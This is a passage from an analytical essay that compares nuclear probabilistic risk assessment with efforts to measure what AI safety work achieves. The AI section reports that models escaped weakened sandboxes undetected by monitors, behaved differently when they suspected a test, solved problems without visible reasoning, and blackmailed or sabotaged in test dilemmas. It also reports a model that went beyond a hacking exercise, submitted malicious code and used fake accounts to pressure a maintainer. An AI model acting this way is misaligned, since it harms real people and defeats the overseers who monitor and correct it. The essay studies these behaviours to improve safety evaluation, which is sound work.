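Nuclear regulators also have to connect small failures to a disaster they have rarely seen. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports one accident that damaged a reactor's core in about 3,840 reactor-years of US operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The accident happened at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. One accident is too few to show whether a new pump or generator was worth buying. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore relies on engineers who measure how often the parts fail and calculate how often they would fail together.

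### From broken parts to a damaged core

This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts list initiating events, such as a broken cooling pipe or a loss of power from the grid, and estimate how often each happens. They then draw an event tree, which branches at every system that should respond, depending on whether that system works or fails. Each path through the tree ends in either a safe shutdown or a damaged core.

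Analysts find the chance that a system fails by drawing a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. They multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each failure along a path to get the frequency of that path. According to an NRC fact sheet, they then add up the frequencies of all the paths that lead to the same outcome.

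The core damage frequency is the total frequency of all paths that end in a damaged core. It is a hazard rate, but for a much milder event than an AI catastrophe. Core damage means the fuel is in a state where its radioactive material could seriously harm the public if it escaped, but often most of it doesn't escape.

### A backup generator and a shared cause of failure

A reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, close to the US average for 1980 to 1996 in the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule*. It then relies on diesel generators, each of which fails 5 percent of the time. If they all fail, the plant has a blackout. Suppose also that one blackout in ten lasts long enough to damage the core.

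With one generator, the core damage frequency from blackouts is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 250 per million reactor-years. With a second generator that fails independently of the first, both fail 0.25 percent of the time, and the frequency falls to 12.5 per million reactor-years.

If each generator is out of action 5 percent of the time, two that fail independently are both out 0.25 percent of the time. But if one in ten of a generator's failures has a cause that stops every generator at the plant, such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel, shared causes alone stop them all 0.5 percent of the time, which is twice as often.

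| Generators | Core damage per million reactor-years, independent failures | The same, with one failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 35 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 25 |

The second generator now cuts the frequency by a factor of 7 instead of 20. The third cuts what is left by 28 percent instead of 95 percent, leaving the plant with 40 times the risk that the independent calculation gives. Adding more generators can't bring the frequency below 25. In Jones's terms, the removable share is 90 percent if the plant only adds more of the same generator. To go lower, the plant needs protection that the same flood can't reach.

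A single cause can disable several backup systems at once. When Hurricane Andrew hit the Turkey Point plant in Florida in 1992, water damage to one set of switchgear disabled five generators. The plant still had four others, including two added because of a new NRC rule. The NRC thinks that without those two, the only generator left at one point would probably have failed from overload, leaving the plant without AC power for two and a half hours. In a 1990 study of five plants, the NRC acknowledged that analysts had understood such failures less well in 1975. It also advised caution about any estimate of core damage frequency below 10 per million reactor-years.

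### What refits cost and what they achieved

The NRC ordered many changes to existing plants after Three Mile Island. *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, examined how the NRC chose these changes. According to the report, the industry put the cost of refits at up to $90 million for each of the 35 oldest plants. NRC staff had not analysed whether individual changes would substantially improve safety.

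Some nuclear safety measures did not make plants safer. Two utilities spent about $100,000 per plant on instruments to measure a chemical that helps control the nuclear reaction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later decided that the accidents the instruments were meant to guard against posed no significant risk to the public. A revised test requirement made diesel generators less reliable.

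The costs and effects of the rule behind Turkey Point's extra generators are much better documented. Since 1988 the NRC has required every plant to be able to cope with a blackout for a set number of hours. It expected the rule to lower the average frequency of core damage caused by blackouts from 42 to 16 per million reactor-years. Its later review estimated that the frequency had fallen to 10. The rule cost $237 million instead of the expected $61.5 million, mainly because utilities bought 19 power supplies that the NRC had not anticipated.

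The rule cost about $2.2 million per reactor across 108 reactors and removed about three-quarters of the estimated risk from blackouts. If the reactors ran for another 25 years, the rule would prevent 0.086 core damage accidents on average, at about $2.7 billion per accident prevented. Few safety measures against rare disasters have figures this specific for both cost and effect.

The effect is still an estimate. The 42 and the 10 come from different sets of risk studies, so some of the fall may come from changes in method. The studies may also have used the wrong frequency for losses of outside power. At eight plants, the record suggests that the frequency they used was too low by factors of 2 to 39. The evidence about the generators is firmer, because engineers could count failures. Average generator reliability was below 95 percent at 11 of 78 plants before the rule and at 3 of 102 afterwards.

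The benefits also varied widely. Turkey Point's new generators and connections cut its estimated blackout frequency by more than 99 percent, but the two generators lowered its total core damage frequency by only 20 percent, because other kinds of accident could still damage the core. At the Monticello plant in Minnesota, a procedure for switching off inessential equipment to save the batteries lowered core damage frequency by 17 percent. A new generator cost about $9 million at one plant, while a new procedure costs very little.

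It is harder to establish how much safety requirements have added to the cost of building reactors. A new requirement during construction adds equipment, but it can also cause redesign and delay, which increases the interest owed on loans. Inflation and poor management also raise costs. GAO found that utilities seeking an operating licence usually made the changes that NRC staff asked about, even when no rule required them, because this was cheaper than waiting for a formal decision. The money spent on these changes therefore paid for an earlier opening as well as any improvement in safety.

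The cost of the blackout rule is ambiguous for a similar reason. Utilities wanted the extra power supplies partly because they could then repair other generators without shutting down the reactor. The NRC values this flexibility at $50 million, which would reduce the rule's net cost to $187 million. Counting the full cost as safety spending would make safety look too expensive, as it would for AI safety research that also improves products.

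### Lower estimates and safer reactors

*Safety and Operational Benefits of Risk-Informed Initiatives* (Gaertner, Canavan and True, 2008), a paper from the power industry's research institute, reports that the average estimated core damage frequency at US nuclear plants fell nearly fivefold between 1992 and 2005, to 20 per million reactor-years. To check whether the plants or the models had improved, the researchers put recent equipment data into one of the NRC's older models and changed nothing else. The estimate fell fourfold, so most of the improvement seems to come from plants breaking down less often.

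A comparison between countries is less reassuring. The figures in the table come from *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They cover only accidents that begin inside a running plant, not those caused by floods, earthquakes or tsunamis.

| Reactors | Average estimated core damage per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| US pressurised-water reactors, second generation | about 20 |
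| Japanese pressurised-water reactors, second generation | 2.5 |
| New US designs, third generation | 0.34 |

The Japanese reactors are similar to the American ones, yet their estimated risk is roughly ten times lower. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japanese utilities added emergency equipment and then a separate backup facility, and each addition cut the estimated risk by about half. Narukawa and colleagues think these additions explain only part of the gap. Japanese analysts also tend to assume lower failure rates for important parts such as generators and pumps, and they model accidents differently.

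Many of the Japanese estimates are also higher than those for the same plants in 2004, before the post-Fukushima equipment existed. Better equipment can't have made the plants more dangerous, so the earlier studies must have been too optimistic. Narukawa and colleagues warn that a utility could use such a low estimate to argue against further improvements.

The figures for new designs come from studies done before any of the reactors had operated. The lowest, for the ESBWR, implies one core damage accident in 59 million years of operation. An estimate this low depends more on whether the analysts have identified every way such an accident could happen than on the reliability of pumps and valves, which engineers can test.

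### The accident record

After Fukushima, several researchers estimated accident rates without using risk models, by dividing the number of accidents by the years of reactor operation. Their results, listed by Siu and colleagues, range from about 100 to 2,000 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. When external hazards are included, US plants' own risk studies give between 4 and 100, with an average of 50.

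Two related studies extend this approach to smaller incidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses 99 incidents and concludes that nuclear events costing more than a billion dollars happen about a hundred times as often as standard estimates imply. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) compiles more than three times as many accidents as studies based only on the international severity scale. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that plants' risk studies consider only the reactor core and leave out the pools that hold used fuel.

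Siu and colleagues reply on behalf of the regulator that dividing accidents by years treats all reactors as the same. The world's reactors differ in design, site and regulation, and most have changed since Three Mile Island. Siu and colleagues still see some value in the comparison, because a large gap should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

At a rate of 50 accidents per million reactor-years, US reactors would be expected to have roughly 0.19 accidents in 3,840 reactor-years, with about a 17 percent chance of at least one. Three Mile Island is therefore weak evidence against the US models. One worldwide count lists six damaged reactors in 15,400 reactor-years, or four accidents if Fukushima's three reactors count as one. At the same rate, the chance of four or more accidents is below 1 percent. Either many of the world's reactors were much more dangerous than today's American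 ones, as the regulator argues, or the models leave out important ways for accidents to happen.

Nuclear risk models have left out or neglected accident risks before. The Reactor Safety Study gave fires only cursory treatment, and analysts developed detailed fire models after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. They began to take accidents during shutdown seriously after a 1990 French study found that these could be as likely as accidents at full power. Published uncertainty ranges typically span a factor of ten or more, and they don't account for scenarios nobody has thought of.

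Siu and colleagues point out that the difference between a model's estimates with and without a refit is less sensitive to many errors than either estimate alone. But this helps more with measuring the absolute reduction in risk than the percentage reduction. Suppose a model estimates an accident frequency of 50 and a refit removes 30, or 60 percent. If the model has missed other accidents with a frequency of 250, which the refit doesn't affect, the refit still removes 30, but that is only 10 percent of the true risk. The risk-reduction functions of Jones and of Trammell and Aschenbrenner both use percentages, so a missing scenario would make them too optimistic even if the test of the safeguard was sound.

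### The price of a dose of radiation

To decide whether a refit is worth its cost, the NRC puts a price on the radiation exposure the refit would prevent. The unit is the person-rem, which is one rem of radiation received by one person. A release that gives 0.1 rem to each of 1,000 people adds up to 100 person-rem.

The NRC calculates its price per person-rem by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the chance that one person-rem causes cancer or another serious health effect. In 1995 it multiplied $3 million by 0.00073 and rounded the result to $2,000. According to an NRC summary of the change, the earlier price of $1,000 had also covered property damage, while the new one covered only health effects. A notice in the Federal Register (2022) gives the updated price as $5,200, based on a value of $9 million per life.

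The NRC estimates that the blackout rule will prevent 178,000 person-rem of radiation exposure. At the old value of $1,000 per person-rem, that is worth $178 million, slightly less than the rule's net cost of $187 million. At $5,200 per person-rem, it is worth about $926 million, so the rule appears well worth its cost even after some allowance for inflation.

The effectiveness figure is as uncertain as the price. The net cost is about $1,050 per person-rem, but an earlier analysis, NRC (1997), estimated $4,750 for the same rule using a different method. The NRC considers the higher figure too high, partly because a few plants with very high costs distort the average. About 70 percent of reactors probably paid less than $1,000 per person-rem. So even with detailed plant models and known costs, the two estimates differ by a factor of 4.5.

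### Why AI is harder to model

Engineers can list a reactor's parts, and the physics of overheating fuel does not change from year to year. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI systems, by contrast, are general-purpose and operate in open-ended settings, so nobody can list in advance all the ways they might fail. Leading AI models also change too quickly for analysts to build up the kind of failure data they have for reactors.

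AI developers do have one advantage over nuclear operators, which is that their tests are easier to run. The NRC once expected a plant to show 69 generator tests in a row without a failure, and even that record gives only 50 percent confidence that the generators are 99 percent reliable. A developer can run a model through thousands of tests in a day. But the results are useful only if the model behaves the same way in situations where a failure could cause real harm.

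Tests can overstate the reliability of even diesel generators. At two plants that the NRC checked, the utilities' reliability figures were 5 to 7 percentage points higher than a count based on longer running tests and real emergencies. The error grows when analysts multiply probabilities. If a generator fails 5 percent of the time in tests but 11 percent in emergencies, two independent generators will both fail almost five times as often as one would expect from the tests. An AI model that recognises when it is being tested could create a far larger gap, and in every safeguard at once.

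A deeper problem is that an AI system might act with intent. Fault trees multiply probabilities because parts mostly break by chance, and floods are not aimed at a plant's weakest point. An AI system trying to escape human control could wait until several safeguards were down, or learn which actions its monitors miss. Nuclear analysts have not solved this problem for human attackers either. Siu and colleagues note that the usual estimates leave out security-related scenarios.

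### Risk models for AI in 2026

Researchers have begun to build comparable models anyway, mostly of how people might misuse AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a company's computers, into the number of attempts, the chance that each step succeeds and the resulting harm. Historical data provide a baseline without AI. Experts, or language models standing in for them, then use an AI system's benchmark scores to estimate how it would change each number, and a simulation combines these estimates into a range for the expected yearly damage.

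Researchers have applied this method to several kinds of cyberattack and found that AI increases the risk from all of them, in some cases by helping attackers succeed and in others by letting them attack more often. These models are progress because they show which step of an attack a safeguard should block, but they still rely on expert judgement to link benchmark scores to harm.

Jackson and colleagues also describe a model, a network of linked probabilities that includes defences. In principle, an analyst could strengthen one defence and see how far the risk falls, as NRC analysts do with a generator. But the basic version can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing their methods in response to a stronger defence. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) covers a wider range of hazards, including those from the system's own capabilities. It produces broad risk levels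 with written assumptions instead of frequencies based on past failures.

None of these models yet provides an equivalent of core damage frequency for loss of control over AI. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which type of model suits which risk. They list measuring how well safeguards work among the tasks that current practice can't support. Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent, partly because a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related. In the generator example, that assumption made three generators look 40 times safer than they were.

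Besides using risk calculations, nuclear regulators require plants to withstand a limited set of accidents under cautious assumptions, without estimating how likely each one is, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). An AI regulator could similarly require a company to show that its safeguards would still hold if the model tried to deceive its monitors, or if one monitor failed completely. The regulator could enforce that requirement without a risk estimate, but it would not learn how much the company's safety spending had reduced the risk.

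## Reading effectiveness from progress on AI safety tests

There are many scores from tests of how AI models behave, and some have improved quickly. For example, Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and systems a program can reach. Testers deliberately weaken the sandbox, then give the model a task. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 percent.

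That drop measures what safety work achieves only if safety work caused it, the score reflects how the model behaves in real use, and behaviour in real use determines the chance of catastrophe.

### What training experiments show about effort

The best evidence that safety work lowers a test score comes from experiments that change only one part of a model's training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different extra training. They then counted how often each copy misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table gives the amount of training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

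| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also reasoning about its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

All the copies started from the same model, so differences in general ability can't explain these results. The extra training clearly caused the improvement.

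The third and fourth rows give a rough elasticity. Nearly tripling the data cut the rate of misbehaviour from 3 to 1 percent, so 1 percent more data lowered it by about 1 percent. That is a hundred times the elasticity of 0.01 that Jones guessed for spending and extinction risk. But the last row matches the fourth with a twenty-eighth of the data, so the kind of data matters far more than the amount. To make the advice conversations, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of 1.

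Tokens are therefore a poor measure of effort. A company that copied the final recipe would need only 3 million tokens, but much of the original work went into finding out which data helped. Kutasov and colleagues describe trying many variants of the datasets as one of the most important parts of that work. They give no figure for staff time or money.

Of the two methods that reached 1 percent, only the advice conversations also improved the model's results on separate audits, which look for a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call the other method, training on dilemmas like those in the test, risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Someone who saw only the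 blackmail score would have greatly overestimated what the training achieved.

### Comparing one released model with the next

There is no such experiment for the drop from 39 to 3.1 percent. Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic changed more than one thing between them. The percentages also don't show what the improvement cost.

Measuring the drop from Mythos 5 exaggerates progress, because Mythos 5 was an unusually bad case. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found it the most aggressive model they had tested. Mythos 5.2 is barely better than another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, which scored 3.3 percent on the sandbox test.

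AISI also measures how long its testers need to defeat a model's safeguards against misuse. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable. These times measure the attackers' effort, and calculating a return on safety spending would also require knowing what the companies spent on the defences.

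### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also improve because the model has become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) with general ability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with both general ability and the amount of compute used in training. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

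This can happen without any dishonesty. A benchmark might test whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and a model with more factual knowledge will repeat fewer of them even if its developer did no safety work.

Suppose, as an invented example, that models typically gain 8 points on a safety benchmark for every 10 they gain on tests of general ability. A company spends $50 million on safety, and its next model gains 20 points on general ability and 18 on safety. If the safety work produced all 18 points, it cost about $2.8 million a point. But a typical model with the same gain in general ability would have gained 16 points on safety anyway. If the safety work added only the other 2, it cost $25 million a point.

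This correction can go too far, because companies probably do more safety work on more capable models, in which case some of the typical 8 points also came from safety work. Kutasov and colleagues' experiment could separate the effects of capability and safety work because it kept the underlying model fixed, which correlations between finished models can't do.

*Safetywashing* proposes that AI safety research should concentrate on goals that researchers can separate empirically from general progress in AI capabilities. This is a sensible rule for judging what a safety budget achieved. It is less useful for judging how much danger people are in, because that danger also falls when greater capability makes a model less harmful.

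Since 2024, testers have also found safety properties that get worse as models improve. One is monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can catch a system doing something undesirable. Monitors often read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take the same student about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

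So general progress can raise some safety scores and lower others, and an estimate of progress depends on which tests go into it. Mythos 5.2, for example, chose to overstep less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test, but in AISI's test a pre-release version was better than earlier models at avoiding detection when told to. AISI instructed models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, the pre-release version escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs.

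### Models that suspect a test

A score from the laboratory is useful only if the model behaves in a similar way outside it. That is doubtful when the model can tell that it is in a test. In one of AISI's tests, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports. (An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.)

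A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's narrower measure. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined transcripts of Anthropic's behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript for whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

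The difference between 43 and 96 percent matters a great deal. Suppose that awareness of a test affects a share w of the scenarios. The model misbehaves at a rate a in those and at a rate b in the rest. The test score is then

w · a + (1 − w) · b.

In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, so a is zero and b is the score divided by 1 − w. With a score of 3.1 percent and w at 43 percent, b is 5.4 percent, still far below Mythos 5's 39 percent. With w at 96 percent, b is 78 percent, twice Mythos 5's rate. These figures show that a low score guarantees little when the model usually suspects a test. They are not estimates of how Mythos 5.2 behaves, because neither value of w comes from the sandbox test.

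Awareness might also push the score in the other direction, because a model that thinks a scenario is fake may see no harm in breaking the rules. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size, and nobody can correct the score without one.

An incident in July 2026 shows the problem. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts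 to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results for models from other companies were similar but weaker. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model reasons that the scenario is a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous whatever its intentions.

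AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. Better training would mean that safety work achieved something, but greater awareness may have improved the scores without making anyone safer.

### Behaviour outside the scored tests

Researchers can check a test score against what models do when nobody is scoring them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which Anthropic ran after finding that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those for more cases. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others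 as serious.

Anthropic counted four cases in 9.2 million transcripts, or about one in 2.3 million, while AISI saw unsanctioned actions in more than one run in five. These rates differ by a factor of roughly half a million, though they cover different models and different definitions of misbehaviour. A model's rate of misbehaviour depends on the situation. Anthropic's count doesn't give a rate for ordinary use either, because many of the transcripts come from tests and training. All four incidents happened in exercises from one outside partner, where Claude had been told it had no internet access but a faulty setup had connected it.

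Counts like these also depend on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents. AISI warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its counts of models cheating on tests are lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some cases.

Safety training may also fail to carry over to situations unlike those in the training data, even if the model never suspects it is being tested. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". One reason Lindsey gives for the team's current work is that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

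Kutasov and colleagues are more hopeful because their advice conversations improved behaviour in very different situations. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards. These results show that some safety training generalises, which is compatible with Lindsey's view that it often doesn't. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they lack systematic evidence about how the methods will work on more capable models.

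The effect of safety training can depend on the training that came before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values because the earlier documents were different. An estimate of what alignment training achieves in one model may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the developer repeats the training exactly.

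### The naive calculation

Suppose we ignore all of this and take the sandbox scores at face value. In Gan's model a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard, which is a fall of 0.086 in the logarithm of the hazard. The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is

ln(39/3.1) ≈ 2.53.

Dividing by 0.086 gives about 29 months of research. According to the curve fitted to Barnett's figures, aviation took about 33 years to cut its death rate by the same proportion. But Mythos 5 was already out in June 2026, and Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

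The same method gives very different results on other tests. Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.8 percent of cases in one test, down from 25 percent two generations earlier, according to *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests of a model).

| Test and comparison | Change in rate | Equivalent months of research at Gan's rate |
|---|---|---|
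| Leaving a weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 | 39% to 3.1% | 29 |
| The same test, Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 | 3.3% to 3.1% | 0.7 |
| Destructive actions, two generations to Mythos Preview | 25% to 0.8% | 40 |
| Fictional dilemmas, Sonnet 4 before and after the advice data | 22% to about 1% | about 36 |
| Undetected escapes per attempt, earlier models to Mythos 5.2 | under 15% to 45% | −13 or lower |

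According to the fourth row, 3 million tokens of training data produced as much progress as three years of safety research. The last row implies that more than a year of research has been undone. These numbers can't all measure progress against the same hazard.

One reason is that each test covers only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. If the kind of overstepping in the sandbox test accounts for a tenth of the hazard, cutting that part by 92 percent removes about 9 percent of the total, or roughly one month of research at Gan's rate. If it accounts for half, the same cut removes 46 percent, or about seven months. Nobody knows the actual share, and researchers building quantified risk models for AI rely on expert judgement for the same step from test scores to harm.

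Even for the part of the hazard that the test covers, the rate of misbehaviour is only one factor. That part is roughly

n · r · q,

where n is the number of opportunities to misbehave each month, r is the chance that the model misbehaves at each one, and q is the chance that the misbehaviour leads to catastrophe. The sandbox test measures only r, which fell by a factor of 12.6. Suppose that q tripled, because undetected escapes per attempt rose from about 15 to 45 percent, and that n quadrupled, as Anthropic's compute bill did in the year to mid-2026. The hazard would then fall by only about 5 percent. These are borrowed numbers from unrelated measurements, but they show how easily growth in the other two factors can use up a twelvefold improvement.

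Anthropic has made a similar point about q. *Overview* says that Mythos Preview did better than all earlier Claude models on essentially every safety measure, yet posed a greater alignment-related risk than any of them. Its failures were rarer, but a more capable model can do more damage when it fails.

The company's overall ratings don't follow the sandbox score either. In a June correction to the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic (2026) described that model's alignment risk as "very low". Mythos 5.2 overstepped the sandbox a twelfth as often but got a worse rating, "low", so Anthropic evidently doesn't treat a twelvefold fall on one test as a twelvefold fall in risk. The two ratings may not be comparable, because Anthropic may have become more cautious after the summer's incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the later rating but thinks that such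 ratings ultimately rest on impressions.

Common failures also differ from the rare ones that could end in catastrophe. Many models that leave a sandbox may just be too persistent in finishing a task. Training can remove most of that carelessness and still leave a model that would deliberately seize control if it had a real chance. Kutasov and colleagues concede that their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose a catastrophic action. In the worst case, better test results could accompany higher risk, because training that removes the visible failures also removes the warnings that would have led people to look for the hidden ones.

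### A study that could measure the return on effort

Researchers could learn much more about how safety work affects the behaviour of AI systems. They would need to vary the amount of work at random, record its cost, and measure the results with tests the developers have never seen.

Such a study could test Gan's assumption that half of safety learning depends on dedicated compute. Suppose a company gives twenty safety teams identical copies of a model that misbehaves in 10 percent of test runs. Ten randomly chosen teams get twice the usual compute for a year. If misbehaviour falls at the rate Gan assumes for the hazard, the results would be as follows.

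| Share of learning that depends on compute | Rate of misbehaviour after a year, usual compute | The same, double compute |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Half (Gan's assumption) | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| All | 3.6% | 2.3% |

Testers would need about 10,000 runs per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 3.6 and 2.9 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. AI developers can run tests on that scale. Getting enough teams is harder. Some teams would do better than others through luck or skill, and more runs on the same twenty models would not average out those differences. If the teams' results varied widely, the company would need more teams.

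A company that can't keep half its teams on a smaller budget could stagger the increase, raising every team's budget eventually but in a random order, and compare the teams that already have the money with those still waiting. Both groups would benefit from any general improvement in the company's models over the year, so that improvement would not be mistaken for an effect of the budget. A simple before-and-after comparison, like the one between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, can't separate the two.

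Each team would have to record its staff hours, compute and failed attempts, because counting only the final training data leaves out most of the cost. Each team would also have to keep its findings from the others until the study ended. Otherwise the teams on the usual budget would copy what the richer ones discovered, and the extra money would seem to achieve less than it did. The drawback is that the company would be withholding useful safety knowledge from its own staff during the study, though using research models that never reach customers would limit the danger.

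Outsiders should write and run the tests, without knowing which teams had the extra money. Current outside reviews often fall short of this. When METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, the reviewers worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but reading a company's account of its tests is a weaker check than running new tests.

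Testers would also need to retire each test once the developers had seen detailed results, since a team could then train on similar cases and lower its score without improving anything else. They could add signs of a test to randomly chosen scenarios and leave them out of the others. The difference in behaviour between the two groups would give an estimate of the effect that Cheema finds missing.

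Such a study would replace one of Gan's guesses with a measurement and give economists an elasticity of misbehaviour with respect to safety spending. Economists would still have to assume how much the risk of catastrophe falls when misbehaviour falls.

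## How safety gains are offset

The training experiments measured the effect of safety work on a model with everything else held constant. But a developer that learns how to make its models safer can respond by building a stronger model, releasing it sooner or cutting its safety budget. The gross effect of safety work is the fall in risk if developers change nothing else, and the net effect is what remains after they respond. Peltzman drew the same distinction for drivers. A risk-reduction function should describe the net effect, but tests on models measure the gross effect at best.

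### The break-even point

Suppose a firm plans to run an AI system for 24 months at a hazard of 0.001 a month, which adds up to 0.024. Researchers then find a way to halve the monthly hazard of any system the firm might run. If the firm keeps its plan, the cumulative hazard falls to 0.012.

Instead, the firm decides that it can now deploy a more capable system. If that system would be 1.5 times as dangerous as the old one without the research, the cumulative hazard is 0.018, and the firm has cancelled half of the gain. If it would be twice as dangerous, the hazard returns to its original 0.024. If it would be three times as dangerous, the hazard rises to 0.036, and people would have been safer had the research never been done.

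If the firm also releases the system early, a smaller increase in danger is enough to cancel the benefit of the research. If it runs the new system for 30 months instead of 24, for example, the system need only be 1.6 times as dangerous. In general, when research removes a fraction f of the hazard, the firm cancels the gain if the product of the system's danger and its months of use grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). A month of research at Gan's rate removes 8.3 percent of later hazard, so a system only 9 percent more dangerous cancels the gain.

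### Safety work that makes models more capable

Safety work sometimes makes AI systems more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. This teaches it to refuse harmful requests, but also to do what users ask, which makes it a more useful product. The economist Philip Trammell points out in *Notes on risk compensation* that the method may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they would have otherwise.

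The AI Futures Project includes a spillover of this kind in its forecasts. It considers a rule under which companies use 70 percent of their compute to serve customers, 25 percent for safety research and 5 percent for capability research. It assumes that the safety research advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so the effective compute for capability research doubles from 5 to 10 percent. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, capability advances 41 percent faster at any given level of capability than it would without the spillover.

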